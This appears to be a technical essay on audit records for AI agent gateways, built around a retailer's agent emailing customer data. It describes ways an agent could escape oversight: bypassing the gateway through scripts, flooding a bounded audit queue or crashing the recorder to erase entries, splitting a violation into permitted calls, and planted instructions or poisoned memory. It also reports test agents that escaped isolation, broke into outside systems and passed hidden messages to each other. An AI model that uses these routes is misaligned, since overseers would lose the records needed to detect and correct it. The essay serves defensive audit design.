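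### Recording decisions or recording effects

Fatmi deliberately leaves effects out of Faramesh's log, which records what the system decided. Other logs record what the tools did. This lets the component that makes the decisions log each one without relying on dozens of outside tools to report back. An auditor gets a complete list of decisions, provided that every action passes through that component. Fatmi acknowledges that the log doesn't prove that other systems complied.

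Tallam's architecture combines decisions and effects in one record. The deciding component creates a provisional record with the chain of authority, the decision and the policy clauses. The controls that carry out the decision, such as the network control, each sign a report of what they did. The system then adds these reports to the provisional record and seals it. If a mail server reports a bounce an hour later, for example, the correction goes into a new record that refers to the sealed one.

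In this design, an auditor must not take a missing report from the network control as evidence that the email stayed inside the company. Tallam requires any reconstruction from partial evidence to include everything the agent may have done, and a prototype met this requirement in 1,000 synthetic workflows. This tested the method for combining records, not live agents. Fatmi's measurements come from synthetic requests on a single computer, so neither design has much evidence from real use.

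Tallam's approach is the better starting point for observe mode. When a system enforces its decisions reliably, "deny" is good evidence that the action didn't happen. In observe mode it isn't, because the gateway forwards the email either way. The retailer therefore needs reports from further along the email's path even to tell whether the file left the company.

Tallam's format still needs two additions for this purpose. The controls report whether they carried out an instruction, but in observe mode they receive none, so they would have to report what passed through them. The mail server also has to be a source, because a network control can't confirm that the recipient's server accepted the message. For replay, Fatmi's state digest or the stored inputs would fill another gap, since Tallam's rules can depend on earlier events in a session but the record has no separate field for that history.

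### A sample record

The following record for the retailer's email combines these elements. The names, times and shortened digests are invented.

```yaml
record:
  id: gr-58213
  task: complaint-7741
  attempt: 1
  retry_of: none
  parent_action: none

policy:
  id: customer-data-email
  version: 12
  text_digest: sha256:9c41...e07b
  rule_matched: outside-address-needs-approval
  mode: observe
  mode_reason: set by administrator
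  inputs:
    recipient_outside_company: true    # from the tool call
    data_kind: customer-records        # from classifier, version 2.3
    records_in_file: 40                # counted by the gateway
    approval: none-found               # approval system, 10:02:07
  verdict: require-approval
  response_to_verdict: forwarded-unchanged

action:
  agent: customer-service-agent, version 3.4
  acted_for: [support-lead, support-team]
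  instruction_origin: undetermined
  tool: email.send
  target: claims@parcel-help.example
  arguments_digest: sha256:51d8...a3f0
  arguments_copy: restricted store, delete after 30 days
  attempted_effect: 40 customer records reach an outside address

stages:
  proposed:
    time: 2026-09-14T10:02:07Z
    source: program running the agent
  evaluated:
    time: 2026-09-14T10:02:07Z
    source: gateway-2
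  sent:
    time: 2026-09-14T10:02:07Z
    source: gateway-2
  acknowledged:
    time: 2026-09-14T10:02:08Z
    source: email tool
    result: queued
  confirmed:
    time: 2026-09-14T10:02:11Z
    source: retailer's mail server
    result: recipient's server accepted the message
  reversed:
    status: not-attempted

realized_effect: file of 40 customer records delivered to recipient's server

evidence_limits: to be completed
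```

An auditor can tell from the "inputs" block alone that the email broke the rule, because the address was external, the file contained customer records and no approval existed. The response "forwarded-unchanged" and the mail server's confirmation show that the violation took effect. If the gateway had held the email, the record would have the same verdict but a different mode and response, and no entries after "evaluated".

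The stages arrive at different times and from different systems, so the retailer would probably store them as separate entries with the same record identifier and display them together. The mail server can then add its confirmation without anyone editing the gateway's entry. The empty "evidence_limits" block is for what these systems could not observe.

### Detail and privacy

Recording the full attachment would put a second copy of the 40 customers' data in the log, where auditors, developers and perhaps an outside vendor could read it. But the retailer may have to warn those customers, and it couldn't get their names from a record that held only a digest of the attachment.

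The record should include at least the information needed to apply the rule. This rule depends on whether the file contained customer records, so the label "customer-records" is enough, and the names can be left out. Lumen similarly replaces each sensitive value it finds with a label before storing the finding. In monitoring mode, a key in an employee's prompt still reaches the AI provider, but the log doesn't keep another copy. Tallam allows redaction before the system seals a record, since removing something later would look like tampering.

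The digest of a long file is very hard to reverse, but someone who has the digest of a phone number can find the number by computing the digest of every possible phone number until one matches. Including a key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The sample record has a digest of the whole call, which is harder to guess than a phone number, and the content stays in a restricted store for 30 days. During that time the retailer can identify the customers. Afterwards it can still show that the email broke the rule, but it can't test the content against a new rule.

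That loss seems acceptable for most emails, since the alternative is to keep every customer's data indefinitely in case it is needed to check a future rule. For an email that did break a rule, the retailer could save the list of affected customers before the 30 days end. *Auditable Agents* mentions redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods as possible ways to reconcile audits with data protection, but doesn't establish which would preserve enough detail.

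Different readers also need different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests separate views for users, developers, auditors and the people whom an action affects. A developer fixing the agent needs the errors and the sequence of calls but rarely the customers' names. An auditor needs the policy version, the permissions and any overrides. Each of the 40 customers should be told only that the agent sent their record to an outside address on September 14, what basis the retailer claims for this, who is responsible and what they can do about it.

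## Must the agent wait for the record, and how is the record protected?

In the sample record, the gateway checks and forwards the customer email within the same second, 10:02:07. If the gateway crashes during that second, the contents of the log depend on whether the gateway writes its entry before sending the email, afterwards, or both.

### Writing before, after, or both

| Order of steps | If the gateway crashes between steps | What the log then contains |
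|---|---|---|
| Write, then send | The email never leaves | An entry that looks like the entry for a sent email |
| Send, then write | The email has already left | Nothing |
| Write, send, then write the result | The email may or may not have left | A first entry without a result |

Writing the log entry only after the tool call is convenient because a single entry can include the tool's reply. But if the gateway crashes after the email is sent and before the entry is written, its log has no trace of the disclosure. Writing the entry before the call is safer because every email sent will have one, though the retailer may waste an hour investigating an email that was never sent.

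Writing twice also shows the retailer which entries to investigate, because an interrupted action leaves an entry without a result. If the gateway wrote only before each action, no entry would have a result, and the interrupted email would look like the thousand ordinary ones. After a restart, the gateway can list the entries without results, mark them "unknown" and look each one up in the mail server's log.

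Database designers call the first write a write-ahead log. Microsoft's draft specification for its Agent Governance Toolkit recommends write-ahead logging or an equivalent for production systems, but doesn't require it.

If the action and the record are in the same database, a transaction can close the gap completely, because the database makes either all the changes in a transaction or none of them. Gloo, whose Forge platform runs AI agents, uses a transaction when an administrator overrides a control, for example to let an agent exceed its budget. If the database can't store the record of the override, the override fails too. The retailer could protect changes to its own customer database this way, but not the email, because a database can't remove a message from another company's server.

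### What a buffer can lose

Writing the entry first helps only if it reaches permanent storage before the email leaves. Many recorders keep new entries in memory and save them in batches. If the retailer's agents take 20 actions a second and the recorder saves every 5 seconds, up to 20 × 5 = 100 records exist only in memory. A crash just before a save loses all 100, and a crash at a random moment loses 50 on average.

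Suppose one action in 1,000 is a violation, and violations are unrelated to crashes. A crash that destroys the newest 100 records then has about a 10% chance of destroying the record of at least one violation (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095). That risk might be tolerable, but an agent can also cause the crash, for instance by running a script that uses up the memory of a machine it shares with the recorder. The log would then end just before the actions an investigator most wants to see.

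Waiting until the record is stored avoids this loss but takes time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the checks on tool calls into the core of an operating system, estimates about 1 millisecond for each write to permanent storage. It describes this delay as significant and leaves the feature for later. Its checks that don't use a language model take 11.3 microseconds in total, so waiting for the write would make them take about 90 times as long. But the full set of checks includes a model that judges each call, which takes 358 milliseconds, so the write would add only about 0.3% to the total time.

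At 20 actions a second, writes of 1 millisecond each would keep the retailer's storage busy 2% of the time. At 2,000 actions a second, storage that handled one record at a time would fall behind, so the gateway would have to save several records in each write. The agents would still wait for their records to be saved. The retailer could also make agents wait only for the records it must not lose, such as records of emails to outside addresses, and save records of account lookups in the background.

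### The 8.3-millisecond measurement

*Auditable Agents* reports that checking actions before execution, with tamper-evident records, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The figure comes from *AEGIS*, in which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe their own gateway. Yuan and Zhao also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*. They measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation. The slowest 5% took at least 14.7 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% at least 23.1.

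The AEGIS measurement covered extracting the call from the agent's software, the round trip to the gateway, classifying the call and evaluating the policy. That list doesn't include signing or saving the record. AEGIS does sign its records, but the published figure may leave out the time this takes, so it's weak evidence about whether waiting for the record would delay an agent too much.

The workload was also easy, because the test ran locally and made its 1,000 calls one after another. A gateway in another data center would add network time, and the test didn't measure what happens when hundreds of agents call at once. Yuan and colleagues don't describe what the calls did. The figure also excludes human approval. When AEGIS holds a call for a reviewer, the agent's software checks for a decision every 2 seconds, so the call can wait almost 2 seconds after the reviewer clicks "Allow".

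Two other papers suggest that the cryptography takes very little time. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), creating a signature took about 102 microseconds and extending a hash chain took less than 15, although that system saves its audit log in the background. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured an average of about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, over 5,000 runs on a laptop, but didn't test heavy load. A call to a language model usually takes a second or more, so speed is a poor reason not to wait for storage at the retailer's scale. A better reason is that an agent that has to wait for storage stops working when storage fails.

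### Fail-open and fail-closed recording

Recording is fail-open if actions continue when the recorder fails, and fail-closed if they stop. Microsoft's specification is fail-open: audit capture "MUST NOT block the critical path of governance decisions". Events go into a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and a background process exports them every 2 seconds, or sooner if 100 are waiting. At 20 events a second, a crash would usually lose no more than about 40 events.

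An outage does more damage. After five failed exports in a row, the background process stops trying for 60 seconds. About 1,200 new events arrive in that minute, so even a queue that was empty at the start overflows and loses at least 176. The software must count the events it drops, but the count doesn't include their contents.

When the queue is full, the software drops the oldest event first. An agent that emails the customer file during an outage could push the entry for that email out of the queue by making about a thousand more calls. The specification lists flooding the log as a threat and the limited queue as one of the defenses. The limit protects the machine's memory, but it can also discard the entry an attacker wants to remove.

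The specification also states that "actions cannot be authorized without audit capture". This is consistent with the rule against blocking only if "capture" means creating the entry in memory. The function that saves an entry must not report errors to the software that called it, so the gateway cannot hold the email when a save fails. An operator who wanted fail-closed recording for emails would have to build a separate confirmation step.

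The specification also proposes detecting missing entries by looking for gaps in sequential identifiers, but it defines the log entry identifier as a random string. A counter would work better if the gateway assigned each number before the entry joined the queue. A jump from 5,017 to 5,019 in the log would then mean that one entry is missing.

Gloo uses both approaches. It writes each ordinary governance decision to two tables without waiting for either write to finish, and a write error never stops an agent. Only the administrator's override is fail-closed. This division is sensible because overrides are rare, a person can try again later, and an unrecorded override could hide a serious abuse. But Gloo also claims that every evaluation leaves a permanent record, which can't be true if agents carry on after a failed write. The two tables can be checked against each other, but a crash before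 either write finishes could prevent both.

There is a good case for fail-closed recording in observe mode in particular, because observe mode never prevents a breach and provides only a record. Tallam cites the classic security principle of compromise recording, under which a system that can't prevent a breach should at least record it reliably. If the recorder is down and the email leaves anyway, the retailer gets no benefit from the check. Tallam's own architecture is fail-closed in a related sense, since an action proceeds only if every control involved has done its part in the decision.

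The argument against fail-closed recording is that it stops harmless work. During a 10-minute outage, it would stop 12,000 actions at the retailer. If one in 1,000 is a violation, it would prevent about 12 unrecorded violations and hold up about 11,988 legitimate actions. It would also let anyone who can fill the log's storage shut down the agents, a danger the 1987 audit guide warned about.

The better rule depends on the action. During an outage, the retailer should probably let account lookups continue but hold emails to unlisted outside addresses, because those emails are few and can't be taken back.

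Whatever rule a company chooses, it should test that rule by making the recorder fail on purpose. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, includes a plan for such a test. The testers would restart the gateway and cut off the service that makes its decisions, then measure what share of the calls that reached the tools have a log entry. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. The plan has no results so far, but the retailer could run a simple version by shutting down its gateway during a busy hour and comparing the mail server's log with the gateway's.

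### Four levels of protection

A record that survives the crash can still change later. An employee who set up the agent badly might want the entry to say 4 customer records instead of 40. *Auditable Agents* grades the protection against such changes on four levels:

| Level | Protection | Effect on the retailer's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change 40 to 4 without detection |
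| 1 | Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before it, so an edit breaks the chain |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the entries without relying on the retailer's system |

Despite the numbering, a level doesn't necessarily include the protection of the levels below it. For example, a hash-chained log in an ordinary file can lose its last entries without breaking the chain. Append-only storage would prevent that loss, but it depends on software that somebody with control of the machine may be able to bypass. A careful company would therefore combine several levels.

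When the protection begins also matters. If the retailer signs last year's log today, the signature can reveal changes made after that, but not any made before.

Routine updates can undermine the protection too. Gloo describes its audit trail as append-only, but its software writes a trace record when an action starts and later patches the same record with costs and tool calls. The record contains a hash of its content. If that hash covers the patched fields, the software has to recalculate it, and a reader can't easily tell a routine patch from a dishonest edit. Adding the costs and tool calls as a second entry avoids the problem.

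### A chain of three records

A hash is another name for the digest that identifies a policy's text. In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's hash from its content and the previous record's hash. For three records with the contents *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃,

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), *h*₂ = H(*r*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*r*₃, *h*₂),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Here is a chain for the retailer's complaint, with invented hashes of four characters in place of the usual 64:

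| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58, agent looks up an account | none | 7c2e |
| 2 | 10:02, agent emails 40 customer records to an outside address | 7c2e | b915 |
| 3 | 10:05, agent closes the complaint | b915 | 40da |

If the employee changes "40" to "4" in record 2, an auditor who recalculates the record's hash gets e3f8 instead of b915, which reveals the edit. The employee could replace b915 with e3f8 in record 2, but it would not match record 3, which still contains b915 as the previous hash. Deleting record 2 is also detectable, because record 3 then refers to a record that no longer exists.

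A more thorough employee would also correct record 3 and calculate a new hash for it, say 16c7. All three records would then be consistent again, so the chain would show no sign of the edit. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this in seconds, even for a long log, because the hash function is public.

Signatures prevent this if the employee doesn't have the signing key, because the old signature on record 2 doesn't match the new content and nobody can create a valid one without the key. They don't help much if the key is on the same machine as the log and the employee controls that machine. They also can't protect the retailer's customers from the retailer, which can sign a false log.

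A chain protects only the fields that go into the hash. Microsoft's specification warns that the current version leaves five optional fields out of the hash, including the approver, the policy version and the hash of the action's arguments. These fields are planned for the next version. The warning doesn't mention that the hash also leaves out the policy decision and the matched rule. Somebody could change the decision from "deny" to "allow", and the chain would still pass verification unless the entry repeated the decision in a protected field.

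### Deleting the last record

If the employee deletes record 3, record 2 still contains the correct hash of record 1, and nothing in record 2 shows that another record came after it. The employee could also delete record 2, and the log would end with the harmless account lookup at 09:58.

Signatures don't reveal that records were deleted from the end of a log, because the remaining records keep their valid signatures. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested this with a signed log. Verification caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but it missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

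The retailer can fix this by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of records to someone outside the company, such as its auditor. Suppose the auditor receives "3 records, 40da" at 10:06. If the employee later deletes record 3, the log ends with b915 after two records, and the auditor can see that one is missing. If the employee rewrites the whole chain, it ends with 16c7 instead of 40da. Even after the log grows to 5,000 records, the third record's hash must still be 40da. The auditor needs only the count and the hash, so no customer data has to leave the company.

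The copy protects only the records that existed when the retailer sent it. If the retailer sends a hash once a minute, somebody could still delete up to 1,200 of the newest records without detection. The outside party must also be independent of whoever might alter the log. Microsoft's specification allows companies to send an outside service summaries of a session's file changes, each with the number of changes and a hash that covers them. But the current preview version only marks the summaries as "local" and doesn't send them anywhere, so an intruder who controls the retailer's machines could replace both the summaries and the log.

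The specification also arranges the hashes of log entries in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single top hash remains. The tree lets the retailer show that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. If one of the 40 customers asked for evidence, the retailer could give her the entry about the email and those 20 hashes, and she could check them against the top hash held by the auditor. She would then know that nobody had changed the entry since the auditor received the top hash, but not whether the entry was true when it was recorded.

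Buffering makes it harder to tell why records are missing from the end of the log, because either a crash or a person deleting them could be the cause. If the log stops at 09:58 and the gateway crashed at 10:03, the employee can blame the crash for the missing email record. The retailer can rule out that excuse by saving each outside email's record before the email leaves and sending the new hash to the auditor at the same time.

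## What can the record not prove, and how should it say so?

Even if the retailer saves every entry before the action, signs it and sends the latest hash to its auditor, the log can still be an incomplete or inaccurate record of what the agent did. The gateway records only the calls that reach it, and its information about each call comes only from the call itself and from other systems.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

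Suppose the retailer also lets its customer-service agent run short scripts to tidy delivery spreadsheets. A script may be able to open its own network connection, so the 40 customer records could leave the company without any call to the email tool. The log would then show a script run but no email. An agent with a fixed list of tools has few such routes, but one that runs code can reach whatever its machine can.

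Coverage is the share of the agent's relevant actions that pass the interception point. Nobody can work out this share from the log alone, because the log doesn't contain the actions that took another route. *Auditable Agents* sets its own measure of coverage to 100% if no relevant action took place, so an empty log could mean that coverage was 100% or that every relevant action bypassed the interception point.

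The retailer can check for gaps in the agent's log by comparing it with a second log that the agent doesn't write. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's log contains three emails and the gateway's contains four. The agent's log would look the same if the fourth email had never existed. The paper recommends checking each log against the other. An email that appears only in the agent's log may never have gone out, while one that appears only in the gateway's log shows that the agent's log is incomplete.

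The gateway's log also needs to be checked against a separate record, such as the mail server's log. If the mail server sent 412 emails from the agent's account in a week and the gateway has entries for 409 of them, the other three either bypassed the gateway or had their entries lost. But an email that a script sent over its own connection would be in neither log. The retailer can address that only by closing the route, for example by blocking all script connections that don't go through the gateway.

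### The 617 findings

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how tightly public agent software controls its tools. It describes a scanner that reads an agent's code and settings without running them. The scanner uses 57 rules to look for weaknesses such as access keys left in a settings file or a tool that passes the model's text straight to a command line.

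*Auditable Agents* reports that the scanner produced 617 findings in six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence group. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These tools are a problem for coverage because a permitted call can turn into a command with quite different effects. The gateway would log the call but might not record those effects.

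The paper calls these results a lower bound on the problem, which seems too strong. The scan looked for security weaknesses and did not measure whether the six projects kept usable logs. A tool that accepts unchecked input can still log all of it.

The count also includes an unknown number of false alarms. On Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 known weaknesses and raised 6 false alarms. On OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the scanner produced 680 findings, and its automatic sorting classed 615 of them (90%) as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide permissions, so the rate may be lower for the six projects. But the paper doesn't report a manual review of the 617 findings.

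The scanner can miss weaknesses too, since it works mainly on Python code and doesn't follow data from one function to another. The findings are a good reason to inspect an agent's tools before trusting its log, but they don't measure the share of actions that go unrecorded.

### When there is no entry

If the auditor searches the log for emails to outside addresses and finds nothing, there are several possible reasons:

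| Why the search finds nothing | What would help to establish it |
|---|---|
| The agent sent no such email | The mail server's log has none either, and no other route was open |
| The email bypassed the gateway | The mail server's log contains an email that the gateway's log lacks |
| The gateway lost the entry | The sequence numbers have a gap |
| The retailer deleted the entry on schedule | A deletion notice gives the dates and number of deleted entries |
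| The auditor may not see the entry | The search result states which parts of the log it left out |

The last reason is easy to overlook when an AI system does the searching. Suppose a support manager who can access only the support team's log asks an assistant whether any agent has emailed customer records outside the company. Answering "no" could be badly wrong. The assistant should answer that the support team's log contains no such email and that it could not search the sales team's log.

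*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests how AI systems handle incomplete evidence. It scores whether the answer is correct, whether the system recognizes the gap in its evidence, how well it describes that gap, and whether it makes unsafe claims of completeness. In preliminary runs, results varied by model and scenario. Some systems claimed too much, and others were more cautious than they needed to be.

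An auditor who knows that a record is missing can still narrow down what might have happened. In Tallam's architecture, the links between related records can reveal that one is missing. For the customer complaint, suppose the auditor has records of the account lookup at 09:58 and the closing of the complaint at 10:05, and a link points to a missing record between them. The other records show that the agent was allowed to read accounts and send emails, so the auditor has to assume that it may have emailed any data it could read to anyone it could reach.

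More evidence can only narrow this range. If the mail server has a complete log with no email from those seven minutes, the auditor can rule out an email through that server. If the log has one email with an 18-kilobyte attachment, the auditor knows the recipient and the most data the file could have held, though not what the file was.

### A valid signature on a wrong entry

Suppose the gateway's classifier mistakes the customer file for a product brochure. The gateway gives the verdict "allow" and signs the entry. The entry is wrong, even though its signature is valid and the hash chain is intact.

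Checks of this kind make mistakes. *Auditable Agents* reports that AEGIS, the gateway with the 8.3-millisecond delay, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set but also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). AEGIS signs its decisions whether or not they are correct.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists which claims each mechanism can support and what the reader has to trust. A signature supports the claim that a particular key or identity signed the record. Sequence numbers are useful only if the system controls how it assigns them and a reader can detect gaps. A check for missing events works only if somebody can define the expected events without relying on the agent's reports.

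This is one reason the sample record names a source for each input. The statement "classifier version 2.3 labeled the file a product brochure" is true even though the file was not a product brochure. Once somebody discovers the mistake, the retailer can search for every other entry that relied on version 2.3 and check those files again.

Approvals need the same care because *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that agents often record their own approvals. If the agent writes "approved by the support lead" and its software signs the entry, the signature shows only that the entry came from that software. To show that the support lead approved the email, the retailer needs an entry from the approval system.

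### Attempts and effects

Microsoft lists "Audit Logs Record Attempts, Not Outcomes" among the limits of its governance toolkit. The toolkit's log contains what the agent tried to do and whether the policy check allowed it, but not what happened as a result. In the sample record for the retailer's email, the mail server's confirmation provides some evidence of the outcome.

Proof that a message was sent is not enough to answer some legal questions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a basic log that contains each action, its time and whether the policy permitted it. Nobody can tell from this log whether protected data left the company's control. The entry "10:02, email sent, permitted" would be the same whether the agent sent the customer file to a stranger or a brochure to a colleague, so no analysis of the log alone can give the right answer in both cases. The log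 must also record the type of data and the type of boundary it crossed.

The paper applies the same reasoning to whether a person could have intervened, which requires both the authority to stop the action and enough time to do it. The gateway forwarded the retailer's email in the same second that it received the call, so even an employee who was watching the screen and had the power to turn off the email tool would have had no real chance to stop it. The retailer shouldn't count an alert like this as human oversight of that email, although it may help prevent the next one.

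### Four permitted emails

If the retailer's rule forbids emails with more than ten customer records, the agent can send four emails with ten records each. The log then contains four correct "allow" verdicts.

In a similar example from Microsoft, a policy lets an agent read a database and post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel. For now, Microsoft suggests limiting the number of tool calls and scanning outputs for patterns that look like personal data. It is also working on policies that evaluate sequences of actions and on having agents declare their plans in advance.

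Ordinary access rules apply to each request without taking into account what the agent did before, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out. A rule that added up the records sent during a task would catch the four emails if they belonged to one complaint, but not if each belonged to a different complaint, whether one agent sent all four or four agents sent one each.

Saved data can also create the connection. *Auditable Agents* mentions that when agents serve several people from shared memory, material saved for one user can be reapplied to another, even without an attacker. The retailer's agent might save a forwarding address from one customer's complaint and use it when handling the next customer's.

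A record should state how much history the gateway checked against the rule. An entry that reads "Allow, based on this call alone" shows the auditor that the gateway did not check for a forbidden sequence of calls. If the entries include recipients and record counts, the auditor can look for such a sequence afterwards. The auditor would easily find four emails of ten records each sent to the same address, but would struggle to connect them if they went to different addresses belonging to the same person.

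### The agent's reasons

Many agents explain their actions. The retailer's agent might write, "I sent the file so that the claims team could compare delivery addresses." The same model wrote both this explanation and the tool call, but the explanation may not match what caused the call. The agent could have been following an instruction planted in the complaint, which the explanation doesn't mention.

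*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that the system that took an action may also produce the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence that people use to justify it. All three could then repeat the same mistake. The explanation is still worth keeping because it may lead an investigator to the right document. But the record should label it as the agent's statement, note whether the agent wrote it before or after the action, and keep it out of the inputs used to decide whether a rule was broken.

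A list of what the agent had read before the call is better evidence of the cause. The retailer could also rerun the complaint in a test system, 20 times with the suspicious paragraph and 20 times without it. If the agent tried to send the file in 17 runs with the paragraph and in none without it, the paragraph very probably contributed. The test needs the original inputs and the same model version. Even then, the results only show how the agent tends to behave, and the original run may have been unusual.

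The cause may also predate the task. The OpenClaw scan found an extension with instructions for the agent to edit a memory file that influences its behavior in later sessions. If something similar had happened to the retailer's agent in August, the records for the September complaint might not show it.

### Finding the responsible agent without logs

Sometimes an investigator has no logs. For example, a report written by several agents may end up in an email, with nothing to show which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to recover that attribution from the text.

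Each agent has a secret key. As it writes, the software slightly changes the probabilities of the next word or word fragment (token) in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor with a list of all the keys can later measure how well the text fits each agent's pattern. For agent *a*, let *x*ⱼ(*a*) be the fit of the token at position *j*. The score for a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t* is the average fit:

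*f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊w₋₁(*a*)) / *w*

The agent with the highest score is the likely author of that stretch of text. The software then uses changes in the leading agent's margin over the others to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models using the text alone got less than 33% right. Two existing methods for marking text also did well. The better one was only about 2 to 7 percentage points behind the new method in each setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from marking the text at all.

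A second experiment is closer to what an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had already identified the responsible agent. They removed the agents' names and tried three ways of searching for that agent:

| How the search reads the transcript | Names present, unmarked text | Names removed, unmarked text | Names removed, marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
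| All at once | 54.3% correct | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| By repeated halving | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The near-zero results without marks are unsurprising because the search had to name an agent and the transcript no longer contained names. The main comparison doesn't include random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time if there were four agents. When the names were missing, marked text improved accuracy in finding the step where the task went wrong by only 1 to 4 points.

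Even with the names present, the best search identified the responsible agent in only about half the cases. The retailer should therefore be careful about blaming an agent based on an automatic reading of any log, including a complete one.

The method also requires every agent to mark its text as it writes, and somebody to keep the keys. A company that uses a model through an outside service usually can't change the token probabilities itself. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and Nian and colleagues did not test whether somebody could deliberately remove or forge them. Marks might show which agent wrote the retailer's email, but not whether a manager had approved it. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that the method can't check policies or repair altered records.

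Nian and Zhao co-wrote *Auditable Agents* and the papers on the scanner and the text marks. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that it relies on its authors' own tools and that independent replication would strengthen its case.

### The evidence-limits block

The sample record's "evidence_limits" block is still empty. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests putting general rules in the documentation and specific details in each action's record, and the same division works for limits. If every entry repeated the same warnings, people would soon stop reading them. The paper also warns that a checklist can become a formality without changing who can intervene or repair the damage.

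Limits that apply to every action belong in one statement for the whole deployment. *Auditable Agents* proposes a similar disclosure, the Auditability Card. Its six questions cover which actions the system records, which phases of the work, which policies somebody can check, who was responsible, what protects the records, and what happens if logs are missing. In the paper's partial card for AEGIS, the answer to the last question is that the system has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

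The retailer's statement could look like this, again with invented details:

```yaml
coverage_statement:
  id: support-agents
  version: 7
  interception_point: gateway-2, between agent and tools
  channels_covered: [email tool, account lookup, complaint system]
  channels_not_covered:
    - network connections opened by the agent's scripts
    - files that other agents collect from the shared folder
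  last_test: 2026-09-07, 50 test emails, 50 entries found
  effect_validator:
    who: retailer's mail server
    independence: separate from agent and gateway, run by the retailer
    cannot_confirm: whether anyone opened, copied or forwarded a file
    if_no_confirmation: mark effect as unknown and alert support team
  integrity: hash-chained and signed, latest hash to auditor every minute
  if_logs_missing: use mail server's log and auditor's hashes
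```

The block in the email's own record then needs only a reference to this statement and the limits that can differ between actions:

```yaml
evidence_limits:
  coverage_statement: support-agents, version 7
  evaluation: finished for all 20 rules
  history_used: this task only
  undecidable_rules:
    - rule: contractor-needs-current-contract
      missing: contract status of parcel-help.example
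  redacted: customer names, in restricted store until 2026-10-14
  effect_evidence: recipient's server accepted message, 10:02:11
  integrity: signed, auditor received hash at 10:03:00
```

The two blocks name the validator, its evidence and its independence instead of calling the effect "verified", as *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends. The "if_no_confirmation" line states what happens if the check fails, which the paper also recommends. Few public descriptions of agents are this specific. Of the 63 research papers and other documents examined in the paper, 37 clearly described monitoring or logs, but only 4 clearly described an independent validator. One person made most of these judgments, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

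Whether a source counts as independent evidence also depends on the question. The mail server's record is good evidence of delivery because it doesn't rely on the agent's account, but it adds little evidence about whether the file contained customer data. A second language model that reads only the agent's summary is a weak check on either point. If the retailer uses an AI system to audit the log, *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* recommends recording which entries that system examined, under which policy version, and with which model or instructions. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether a new finding comes from a change in the agent's behavior or in the auditing system.

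The software should fill in the record's block from what happened during the check. If a person or a template fills it in, "evaluation: finished" will probably appear even when the evaluation failed. The retailer can review the block now and then and move any field that had the same value in the last 10,000 records to the deployment statement. The test result in that statement needs a date and a number, because the true loss rate could be as high as 6% even if no entries were missing for 50 test emails, and the test covered only one route.

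The totals that managers see should also reflect these limits. Suppose the gateway logged 10,000 outgoing emails in September. Of these, 12 broke a rule, and another 60 had no known violation but at least one undecidable rule. If the recorded inputs are correct, between 12 and 72 of the logged emails broke a rule. A monthly report that gives only the figure 12 counts all 60 as compliant and leaves out anything the agent's scripts sent over their own connections.

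## What did records show in the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Both companies had logs of what the agents did. Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins for months, while OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after receiving several early warnings.

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can break into a target computer. The companies had switched off safeguards that ship with their public models and relied on isolating the tests from the internet. The isolation was supposed to block the agents, so this was not observe mode. But once it failed, both companies had records of harmful actions and nothing that reliably stopped them, much like the retailer with its gateway in observe mode.

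### Early warnings at OpenAI

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13 while working on a test called ExploitGym. They had reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Since May, agents had also used Artifactory to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended.

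OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this well before July 11. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory went down, responders found that it had been under unauthorized administrator control. They took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

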